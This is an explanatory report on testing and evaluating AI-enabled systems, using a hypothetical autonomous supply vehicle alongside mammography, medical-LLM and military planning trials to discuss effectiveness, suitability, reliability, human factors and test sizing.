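This requirement conflicts with safety. In the earlier invented results, the only decision threshold that met the commander's limit on misses caused 15 needless stops an hour, or 12.5 per run. At six minutes each, these stops would add 75 minutes, and almost no runs would finish on time. A faster restart might solve this without changing the detector. If the vehicle could clear a false stop in 30 seconds, perhaps by checking a few more frames while stationary and then restarting by itself, it could make 20 such stops and still arrive within the hour.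 About 98 per cent of runs would then be on time, although the engineers would have to show that the quick restart didn't endanger anyone.

False stops may also come in clusters, for example on evenings with low sun. If one run in ten averages two false stops and the others have none, the overall average is still 0.2, but only 94 per cent of runs are on time instead of 98. At higher rates, clustering can increase the share of runs that are on time. If one run in ten averages ten false stops and the others have none, the overall average is 1.0 and 90 per cent of runs are on time instead of 74, because most of the stops delay runs that are already late. Testers should therefore record the number of stops in every run.

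### What breaks the link

The calculation assumes that only the detector changes. If slower loading adds five minutes to each run, a single false stop makes the run late, and at an average of 0.2 false stops per run, the share of runs on time falls from 98 to 82 per cent. Someone looking only at the deliveries might blame the detector, even though it hasn't changed.

Queues can make delays grow much faster than the number of stops. Suppose that one supervisor clears the stops for a whole fleet and spends an average of three minutes on each. With two stops an hour, the supervisor is busy a tenth of the time, and the simplest queueing model gives an average of 3.3 minutes from stop to release. With 16 stops an hour, the supervisor is busy 80 per cent of the time, and the average rises to 15 minutes. Eight times as many stops cause 36 times as much delay. (The model somewhat overstates the wait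 for a small fleet, because a vehicle that is already waiting can't stop again.)

The supervisor may also stop paying attention. At 12.5 false stops per run and two real encounters an hour, about 88 per cent of stops are needless, so a supervisor who released the vehicle without looking would usually be right. The opposite mistake is to trust the system too much. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

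People can also do worse when the system fails to report something. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. If a supervisor behaved the same way, a base that had tested the supervisor without the detector would expect the supervisor to miss 29 per cent of the people the detector missed, but the actual figure would be 61 per cent.

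Introducing the vehicle may change the job. Pedestrians who learn that it always stops may walk out in front of it, which increases the number of encounters. Kitchens that no longer have to book a driver may order smaller loads more often. People can also get worse at doing the job the old way. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Sánchez points out that something else, such as a change in the patients, could explain this difference. Still, a base that plans to fall back on its trucks shouldn't assume its drivers will be as good after a year without practice.

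Finally, an adversary can make correct behaviour harmful. Anyone who knows that the vehicle stops for people can block the road to the clinic by standing in it, and the detector's recall would remain perfect. DefenceTalk describes a similar problem for convoys of self-driving army trucks, where the whole convoy becomes vulnerable if one truck halts at an obstacle it can't handle. A measure of effectiveness for a convoy under attack would have to count the trucks that arrive rather than the obstacles they detect.

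### A trial with all three kinds of measure

Breast screening is an unusually complete example. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

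The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore compared two ways of running a screening programme, so its results can't be credited to the model alone.

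| Measure | Kind | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | Performance | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | Effectiveness | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Reading workload for radiologists | Suitability | 44 per cent lower | Baseline |

The first measure supports the claim that AI-supported reading finds more cancers. Sánchez reports a 29 per cent increase (95 per cent confidence interval, 9 to 51 per cent), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gommers and colleagues found the same specificity in both groups, 98.5 per cent, so the gain didn't come from more false alarms. But finding a cancer helps a woman only if earlier treatment benefits her, and some cancers would never have caused harm.

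The rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, more directly measures whether screening achieves its purpose of catching cancers before they cause symptoms. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial did not show a reduction. It was designed to test only whether AI-supported reading was worse by 20 per cent or more, which the upper limit of 18 per cent narrowly rules out.

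Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at the next screening or later, or never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, views the result favourably because most of the additional cancers were invasive, small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but small cancers could include some that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

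The fall in reading workload helps show whether a programme can keep running with the radiologists it has. Lund University, where several of the researchers work, describes breast radiology as a speciality in short supply. A lower workload would not be worthwhile if more cancers were missed, so the workload and interval-cancer results are most useful together. They make a good case for giving most mammograms one human reader with AI support instead of two readers without it.

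### When a good model does not help

The mammography results don't carry over to every kind of work with AI. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to name the possible conditions and decide how urgently to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

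Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people using the models. The models also gave people no significant advantage in choosing how urgently to seek care.

In conversation with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of cases, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers, perhaps because only about a third of the models' suggestions were right and users couldn't tell which. All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger, so the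 percentages are out of date. But a stronger model can't make up for the facts that users omit or the correct suggestions that they drop unless it also gets better at asking questions and explaining its answers.

A model's advantage can also disappear when professionals use it. Agweyu and colleagues found that Kenyan clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, but treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of their patients, against 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, with an uncertainty range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Reviewers judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of 1,000 serious alerts, but clinicians fully followed it in 19.5 per cent. The trial probably rules out a large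 benefit from the assistant as those clinicians used it, but does not show what would happen if they followed its advice more often.

Other trials have found large gains. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases with or without a model. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output, as a radiologist can by looking at a marked area, but no trial in the review tested this explanation. If it is right, the supply vehicle is fairly likely to benefit, because a supervisor can check most stops by glancing at one picture. A week's deliveries planned by an agent would be much harder to check.

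### A defence experiment

In the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, people and AI systems drew up battle plans. According to the Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the human planners.

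These impressive figures compare the best machine with typical people, and the winner of any contest tends to have had some luck. A fairer comparison would choose the machine first and then test it on new problems. The figures also measure the quality of a plan rather than the result of a mission, and a viable plan can still fail if the enemy does something unexpected or the orders arrive late.

DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the series, shows how much the choice of measure matters. AI systems produced attack plans about 400 times as fast as people, but some of the plans would not have worked, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts a general's restrained account of DASH 2 with an enthusiastic press release from a few days before.

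The published DASH 3 figures also leave out human planners working with the AI, the combination that commanders would probably use. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on difficult medical cases, doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent, and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. A planning staff might do better with AI than those doctors did, but only a test of the staff and the software together would show whether they do.

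### Inferring effectiveness without a live trial

Live trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so testers disagree about how far they can infer effectiveness from component results and simulation. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". In its best-known case, the F-35 fighter, DOT&E credits a simulator with making adequate testing possible, because it could present dense enemy defences that testers couldn't recreate in the open air. Department of Defense guidance from the developmental test office goes further, arguing that comprehensive testing is unrealistic for machine learning and that evaluators will have to interpret results beyond the conditions they tested.

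Another argument for inference is that it is faster than waiting for live outcomes. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. It used version 1.7 of the AI system, and researchers have since evaluated version 2.1. If buyers accepted only live outcomes as evidence, they would always be choosing products based on evidence about older ones.

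The same product also shows what can go wrong with inference. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two versions on past mammograms. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5 per cent, against 45.0 for the older version. An evaluator who looked only at the detected cancers might have predicted a more effective programme, although the new version was no better at flagging the cancers that screening had missed. (Some of those may not have been visible to anyone at the time.)

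Human behaviour is the hardest part to simulate. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) argues that measures of an algorithm are inadequate because people can improve or degrade its results, and that testers can't yet predict human behaviour well even with simple systems. Bean and colleagues tried to predict it by repeating their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real ones and varied less, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the real patients. Examination questions were also a poor guide to how users would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of its users answered correctly.

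For AI agents, the objection goes beyond people. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, including that the system stays the same after its test and that its parts behave together as they do alone. Agents weaken all eight because they choose their own sources and tools, keep memories, and hand work to other agents. Two scheduling agents on the base could each produce a sensible timetable but together send every vehicle through the same gate at eight o'clock, causing a jam that testing either agent alone wouldn't reveal.

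The two sides are closer than this suggests. DOT&E wants testers to compare simulations rigorously with physical tests, and it states in its report that hardware and software alone can't accomplish missions. GAO recommends combining digital twins (detailed computer models of a particular system) with continuing input from users. Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims, such as one limited to a defined set of missions, if the methods mature. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how far a simulation can stray from the conditions in which somebody has checked it.

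The supply vehicle's late deliveries are frequent and mostly harmless, so the base can count them in a live trial, with someone walking beside the vehicle to stop it if necessary. Serious injuries are too rare and too harmful to count this way, so the base has to infer their rate from the detector's misses, as before. Simulation can help test dangerous cases, such as a child running out from behind a lorry, preferably with real supervisors at the screens.

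The live trial can also test the inference. Before it starts, the engineers should write down how many late deliveries they expect. With an average of 0.2 false stops, that would be three or four in 200 runs. If 30 are late, the calculation has left something out, perhaps the queue for the supervisor or the loading time. The estimate of injuries may be wrong for the same reason, since it also depends on what the supervisor does and how often people step into the road. If the prediction is about right, the base has reason to trust the calculation on those roads and in that weather, but not yet in snow or with three times as many vehicles.

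## Measuring whether the system can be kept in use

A trial of a few weeks can show that the supply vehicle delivers on time, but the base then has to keep it running for years with its own mechanics and supervisors. Testers call this operational suitability. The definition in OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022) has 15 elements. (OPTEVFOR is the US Navy's operational test force.) Some, such as habitability, hardly concern a vehicle full of potatoes, but a learned component complicates at least eight of them:

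| Element | Question for the base | What a learned component changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How long does the vehicle run without failing? | A wrong output may leave no trace, and errors cluster in certain conditions |
| Availability | How much of the time is it ready? | A new model version can ground it for re-testing |
| Maintainability | How quickly can staff restore it? | Mechanics can't swap out a bad habit; engineers have to retrain the model, which may create new faults |
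| Safety | Does it endanger anyone? | It can cause harm with no part broken |
| Human factors | Can people work with it? | Its mistakes are unlike human ones, so users find them hard to anticipate |
| Training | Do staff know how to use it? | Lessons go out of date when the model changes |
| Interoperability | Does it work with other systems? | A new version can behave differently through the same connections |
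| Logistics | Can the base supply what it needs? | Data, labels and computing join the spare parts |

For most systems, OPTEVFOR has its testers answer four questions, on reliability, maintainability, logistic support and availability. Availability depends on the other three, so a weakness in any of them should show up as time out of action. Testers still measure all three, because a base that waits weeks for spare parts needs a different remedy from one whose vehicles keep breaking.

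### Failures that nobody notices

The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures, which is operating hours divided by the number of failures. If the vehicle breaks down 20 times in 2,000 operating hours, the mean is 100 hours. If breakdowns occur at a constant rate, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/100), or 99 per cent for a one-hour run. The measure works well for flat tyres, because the vehicle stops and somebody records the failure.

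A missed pedestrian may go unrecorded. At two encounters an hour, a detector at the limit of one miss in 2,000 encounters would miss someone every 1,000 hours on average. If people usually step aside and the supervisor notices only one miss in five, the log will contain one miss every 5,000 hours on average. A less attentive supervisor would log fewer misses, which would make the detector look more reliable.

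Errors also cluster, so the average time between them may not hold in any one condition. In the earlier example, half the detector's misses came from the 1 per cent of encounters that happened in fog. At a steady two encounters an hour, the detector averages one miss every 1,000 hours, but it misses once every 20 hours in fog and about once every 2,000 hours otherwise.

In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense concludes that assessing the reliability of such systems will usually take more than tracking the mean time between failures. Software doesn't wear out, and the timing and size of learned models' errors are unpredictable. The department expects testers to need new metrics, which it doesn't specify, to give decision-makers more information than has been standard, and to keep the full history of a system's reliability.

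Before choosing one, the base has to decide what counts as a failure. The US Army defines this for each system in a document that separates failures that abort the mission from failures of essential and non-essential functions. In *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, Werner, Schumeg and colleagues propose using those categories to weight a detector's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The resulting score is a weighted average, so many small successes can hide a grave error, but the categories are useful without the score. At the decision threshold that met the commander's limit in the earlier example, the vehicle made 15 needless stops an hour. The mean time between failures is less than four minutes if each of those stops counts as a failure, and over 1,000 hours if only misses count.

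### Proposed measures of reliability

One proposal avoids relying on anybody to notice failures in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how robust the classifier is in each. They then weight the cells by the operational profile, which is the mix of conditions and tasks the system will meet in use, with how often each occurs. In outline,

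probability of error per input = sum over all cells of (share of inputs in the cell × error rate in the cell).

With three broad conditions instead of many small cells, and encounters as the inputs, the calculation for the supply vehicle might look like this:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
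| Fog | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00038 |

The total is within the limit of 0.0005. If fog rises to 3 per cent of encounters in winter and daylight falls to 88 per cent, the total becomes about 0.00078 and the vehicle no longer meets the limit, even though the detector is unchanged. A reliability figure for a learned component therefore needs to be reported with its operational profile.

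The method is demanding because testers need a trustworthy error rate for every cell, and images can differ in so many ways that there are an enormous number of small cells. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated a prototype on simplified cases. A base could still use the broad version if it checked for large differences within each condition.

Another approach is to count events in use and compare them with exposure. Pan and colleagues model the number of events in month t as

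expected events = miles driven × e^(α + βt),

where α sets the starting rate and β the trend. If e^β is 0.95, the rate per mile falls by 5 per cent a month, or by 46 per cent over a year. In this scheme, retraining is a repair, and engineers can compare the rates before and after it.

They applied the model to 479 disengagements (occasions when a test car left autonomous mode) that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The simplest version assumes that events vary only as much as chance would produce at the expected rate, so the ratio of actual to expected variation should be about 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. For Pony AI, the uncertainty about the trend is therefore about 1.7 times (the square root of 2.99) what the simple model implies, and an analyst who ignored this could mistake a few lucky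 months for improvement. The cars have changed a great deal since 2019, but an analyst could make the same mistake with newer data.

Disengagements also have the same weakness as the supervisor's log, because an error doesn't cause a disengagement if neither the car nor its driver notices it. The base would have to review a sample of the recordings to estimate what the log leaves out.

It should keep the underlying figures too. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) points out that recording a gradual decline only as a failure, once it crosses a threshold, loses information. If the detector misses 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 6 people per 10,000 in successive months, a pass-or-fail record shows four passes and a failure. The monthly rates would have given the engineers several weeks' warning.

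Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and average the scores across tasks. An agent that plans a route correctly in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They measure robustness to faults as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. An evaluation should report both scores alongside the success rate.

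### Availability and the cost of re-testing

Suppose the base needs the vehicle for 2,000 hours a year and mechanical repairs take up 100 of them. Availability is the time the vehicle is ready for use divided by the total time, here 1,900/2,000, or 0.95. If engineers also update the model twice a year, and each update takes the vehicle out of use for 50 hours of re-testing, the updates take up as much time as the repairs and availability falls to 1,800/2,000, or 0.90.

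A short trial can miss this. OPTEVFOR leaves preventive maintenance out of the calculation if the interval between maintenance is longer than the test. That is sensible for an annual overhaul that happens to fall in a two-week trial. But if testers treated model updates the same way, they would report 0.95 after a three-month trial for a vehicle that achieves only 0.90 in service. It would be better to spread the re-testing hours over the whole period between updates.

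Availability can also be overstated, because downtime is counted only from when someone finds a fault. If mud on the lens made the detector miss half the people in the vehicle's path, the vehicle would count as available until somebody noticed, and a longer delay would produce a higher figure. Testers should therefore measure how long faults go undetected as well as how long repairs take.

A shared model can also put every vehicle out of action at the same time. The two chief measures of sustainment in DoD Instruction 3110.05 (Department of Defense, 2024) are operational availability and materiel availability, which is the share of the whole inventory that is ready for use. Mechanical faults usually affect one vehicle at a time, so a base with ten vehicles can cover for the one in the workshop. If all ten wait for the same re-test, the kitchens get no deliveries by supply vehicle for 50 hours.

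The base can reduce the loss by testing the new version on one vehicle while the other nine keep the old one. Each update then takes up 50 vehicle-hours instead of 500, and fleet availability is about 0.945 rather than 0.90. The base can't do this if the update is meant to correct a dangerous fault in the old version. Under the Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems, testers support the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. For the supply vehicle, the safer mode might be walking pace.

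A lower tolerance for risk lengthens each re-test and so reduces availability. If the commander halved the accepted injury rate, the detector could miss only one encounter in 4,000, and testers would need about twice as many encounters to show that it met the limit. If each re-test then took 100 hours, availability would fall to 0.85 for a vehicle that waits for its own re-test. With a tolerance ten times lower and 500 hours per re-test, availability would be 0.45, and the base would probably go back to using its trucks.

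Whether longer re-testing is worthwhile depends partly on what replaces the vehicle in the meantime. Suppose, as before, that the trucks seriously injure one person per 50,000 hours and the supply vehicle one per 100,000. Using the trucks for another 50 hours during re-testing would cause 0.0005 more expected injuries than using the vehicle would. A bad update that raised the vehicle's injury rate tenfold would add 0.09 over the 1,000 hours until the next update. On safety grounds alone, the longer re-test is justified if it has more than about a 1 in 180 chance of catching such an update. That is a small chance, so late deliveries are probably a stronger argument than safety for keeping the re-test short.

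The base could also update the model less often. That would protect availability for a while, but the things the detector has to recognise will keep changing.

### Data, labels and computing

Besides the parts and tools that keep an ordinary truck running, a learned component needs recent data, people to label the data, computers to retrain the model and a way to install the updated version. The Department of Defense manual makes the program manager responsible for a long-term plan that covers these needs, including whether it is feasible to build data pipelines that keep the model up to date. According to the department's guidebook, test teams and tools that a conventional program could reduce after fielding will have to stay in place.

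Labelling images can take more time than mechanical maintenance. At two encounters an hour, the vehicle meets 4,000 people in 2,000 hours. Each person is in its path for three seconds, or 30 frames, which makes 120,000 images. At ten seconds an image, labelling them all would take about 330 hours, more than three times the hours spent on repairs. Engineers can label a sample instead, but they also have to find the people the detector missed, so they can't look only at frames where it reported someone. A good place to start is the moments when the bumper sensor triggered braking and the detector had reported nothing.

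None of this labelling takes the vehicle out of service, so availability doesn't reflect the work involved. The base should separately record staff hours per operating hour, counting the labellers' time as well as the mechanics'.

Keeping the system in use depends on the contract as well as the equipment. The Department of Defense warns that standard contract terms for "data" may not cover training data, and that those for "software" may not cover the trained model. A base without rights to either would depend on the supplier for every retraining. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, suggest that testers ask whether a procedure exists for replacing the model. If it doesn't, testers should request a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live testing, and note any risk to the mission. The demonstration is inexpensive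 and would quickly show if the supplier had never retrained and redeployed the model before.

### The people who use it

The Department of Defense manual lists eight matters that testers should evaluate where people and the system work together. It doesn't name particular tests, so the measures here are only suggestions:

| Matter in the manual | Possible measure for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
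| The tasks, how the system and its users will do them, and what might prevent success | A list of every step in a delivery, who does it and how it can go wrong |
| Usability | Time and mistakes when a supervisor clears a stop |
| Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload | Misses per encounter; seconds from radio command to braking; deliveries per hour |
| Whether users can predict and interpret its actions, even outside its expected limits | Correct predictions of whether it will stop |
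| Confidence between user and system | How often supervisors rely on it when it is right, and when it is wrong |
| Whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour | Share of staged faults they notice, and how fast they respond |
| Instructions and resources for users | Share of routine repairs that staff complete with the documents provided |
| Effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team | Late deliveries and staff hours with both working together |

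"Workload" in this list means how much work the system can handle. The strain on the supervisor is a separate matter, although the manual elsewhere calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. (The lower reading workload in the Swedish mammography trial was different again, a count of readings.)

To test how well supervisors predict what the vehicle will do, testers can show them recordings that pause a few seconds before the vehicle reaches something, and ask whether it will stop. Testers should choose scenes in which it stops about half the time, so that nobody can score well by always giving the same answer.

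Measuring whether a supervisor notices faults requires a live test, with a dummy on a closed road and a detector that testers can secretly switch off. If the supervisor takes three seconds to notice a fault and press the button, a vehicle moving at 20 km/h travels 17 metres before it starts to brake and another eight metres before it stops. The Department of Defense wants human monitoring to remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue and boredom, so testers should stage some of the faults late in a quiet shift. They should also keep the faults rare, because a supervisor who expects one every ten minutes will watch more closely than in ordinary work.

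The best-known measure of mental strain is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100, with poor performance at the high end. They then compare the six in pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs, so the number of times each is picked serves as its weight:

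workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15.

Suppose a supervisor gives ratings of 70, 5, 60, 30, 55 and 80, with weights of 4, 0, 3, 2, 2 and 4. The weighted score is 950/15, or about 63. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which would be 50 here, so two reports can give different scores for the same shift.

The index is quick and useful for comparing two versions of a screen. But people fill it in afterwards from memory, and a single rating for a shift can hide one frantic minute. No score marks where work becomes unsafe, and a low score may also mean that the supervisor has stopped watching. Testers should also measure performance on the task itself, such as the share of staged faults the supervisor notices.

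Trust questionnaires have a similar limitation. A common one, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), has people rate 12 statements about a system, such as whether it is dependable, on a seven-point scale. A high rating shows that people trust the system, but it doesn't show whether that trust is justified. The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, a belief that the system is dependable, from reliance, which is using it. Trust is calibrated when reliance matches how well the system performs. Suppose supervisors accept 95 per cent of the vehicle's correct reports of a clear road and 90 per cent of its wrong ones. They may report high trust on the questionnaire even though they barely distinguish correct reports from wrong ones.

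As in the delivery trial, the depot's own staff should take part in these tests. The guidebook warns against judging training by how engineers, contractors or "golden" crews perform. It also cites a warning from the Pentagon's AI office that no ready-made measures exist for explanations of a model's behaviour or for behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, so testers will have to devise their own.

### Effective but not suitable

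OPTEVFOR considers suitability "just as important" as effectiveness, because a weapon that always hits its target is no help if it is rarely ready to fire.

The V-22 Osprey is an aircraft that can take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. In 2000, DOT&E judged the Marine Corps version operationally effective but not operationally suitable, citing reliability, maintainability and availability among other problems. The Marines later used it successfully on missions in Iraq, but GAO reported in *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2009) that the three squadrons there had averaged mission-capable rates of 57 to 68 per cent, against a required minimum of 82 per cent. The Osprey's problems were mostly mechanical.

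Google's system for finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina is a closer parallel to the supply vehicle. The system's accuracy held up in a trial in Thai clinics, where it detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for specialists, at almost the same specificity (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*).

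Using the system in clinics was harder. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, watched nurses work with the system and interviewed them. The system rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, partly because many clinics had no room they could darken. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload over slow connections. At one clinic, a two-hour internet failure cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

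The base would do better to set a minimum for each kind of measure than to rank them. The strongest argument for putting suitability second is that its problems are easier to fix. A clinic can buy blinds and a better internet connection, but those purchases won't fix a model that doesn't recognise the disease. The argument often holds when the problems are inexpensive to fix, but the Osprey was still short of its requirement nine years after the test office's verdict. With a learned component, the fix may also involve retraining the model, which then needs new evidence of its performance.

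The Thai case also shows how hard effectiveness and suitability are to separate. The internet failure and the rejected photographs both left patients without a result. Under OPTEVFOR's rule, a problem almost certainly concerns effectiveness if the system is working as designed and has everything it needs. If it isn't working as designed, the problem concerns suitability. The internet failure plainly concerns suitability. The rejected photographs are less clear, because the software did what its designers intended, but in rooms they hadn't planned for.

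### Where safety belongs

The same rule causes trouble for safety, which the National Research Council, OPTEVFOR and the Department of Defense all list as part of suitability. If the supply vehicle injures a pedestrian because its brakes fail, OPTEVFOR's rule makes that a suitability problem. But if it causes the same injury because its detector misses someone it was never trained to recognise, the detector may be working as designed, which would make the collision an effectiveness problem.

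Counting injuries separately by cause can hide the total. Suppose that brake failures cause 0.8 serious injuries per 100,000 hours and missed detections cause another 0.8. An evaluator of suitability who counts only the first and an evaluator of effectiveness who counts only the second could each report a rate below the commander's limit of one, although the total of 1.6 exceeds it by 60 per cent.

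The Department of Defense's AI manual includes safety in both verdicts, which at least keeps either evaluator from ignoring it. The department's guidebook also describes separate safety documents that programmes need before service members can take part in an operational test. A third verdict, on safety alone, fits the commander's tolerance best, because that limit covers injuries from every cause. The evaluators of effectiveness and suitability would still use the same evidence, but neither could treat punctual deliveries or a well-stocked workshop as making up for an injury.

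## Working out how many tests are enough

The commander would tolerate one serious injury per 100,000 hours. After allowing for the vehicle's backup, the engineers turned this into a limit of one miss in 2,000 encounters. If the detector missed nobody in 2,000 test encounters, that would be weak evidence for accepting it, because a detector exactly at the limit would do the same 37 per cent of the time.

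### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the detector misses each encounter with probability p, whatever happened in the others. It gets through one encounter without a miss with probability 1 − p, and through n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers who want confidence C that the miss rate is below p should make n large enough that a detector at the limit would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

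(1 − p)^n = 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With p at 0.0005 and C at 0.95, the detector must complete 5,990 encounters without a miss. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so at 95 per cent confidence n is about 3/p (here 6,000).

At two encounters an hour, one vehicle would need about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of normal working hours, to meet that many people. A fleet of ten would need about two months. A crew that staged one encounter a minute on a closed road could finish in 100 hours, if staged encounters were a fair substitute for real ones.

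Other limits and levels of confidence give these numbers of encounters without a miss:

| Limit on misses | 80 per cent confidence | 95 per cent | 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3,220 | 5,990 | 9,210 |
| 0.00005 | 32,200 | 59,900 | 92,100 |
| 0.000005 | 322,000 | 599,000 | 921,000 |

The first row uses the commander's actual limit. The second would apply if the commander tolerated a tenth as many injuries, and the third if the engineers couldn't justify any credit for the backup.

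Risk tolerance therefore affects the size of the test through both the limit and the confidence level. The limit has a much larger effect: halving it doubles the number of encounters needed, while halving the permitted doubt (from 5 to 2.5 per cent, for example) adds only about 1,390 encounters at the commander's limit. A commander who states an acceptable injury rate but no confidence level leaves part of the decision to the statisticians, who will probably choose 95 per cent out of habit.

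This kind of confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It is easily mistaken for a 95 per cent probability that the detector meets the limit.

A longer test can allow for some misses. At 95 per cent confidence, the number of encounters rises to about 9,500 with one miss allowed and about 12,600 with two. Testers have to decide how many misses to allow before they start. If they planned for 5,990 encounters but extended the test to 9,500 whenever they saw one miss, and passed the detector if it missed no more, a detector with a miss rate exactly at the acceptable limit would have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

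### Accepting a bad system, rejecting a good one

The zero-failure rule controls the chance of accepting a bad detector, but a test can also reject a good one. The short test does this often:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing: no misses in 5,990 | Chance of passing: at most five in about 21,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (twice the limit) | 0.2 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent |
| 0.0005 (the limit) | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
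| 0.00025 | 22 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 0.0001 | 55 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 0.00005 | 74 per cent | 99.9 per cent |

A detector five times better than the limit fails the short test almost half the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times better than the limit. The longer test is much less likely to fail a good detector, but it costs three and a half times as much. A supplier with a good product should be willing to pay for some of the extra testing, while one with a poor product would prefer the short test because its result depends more on luck.

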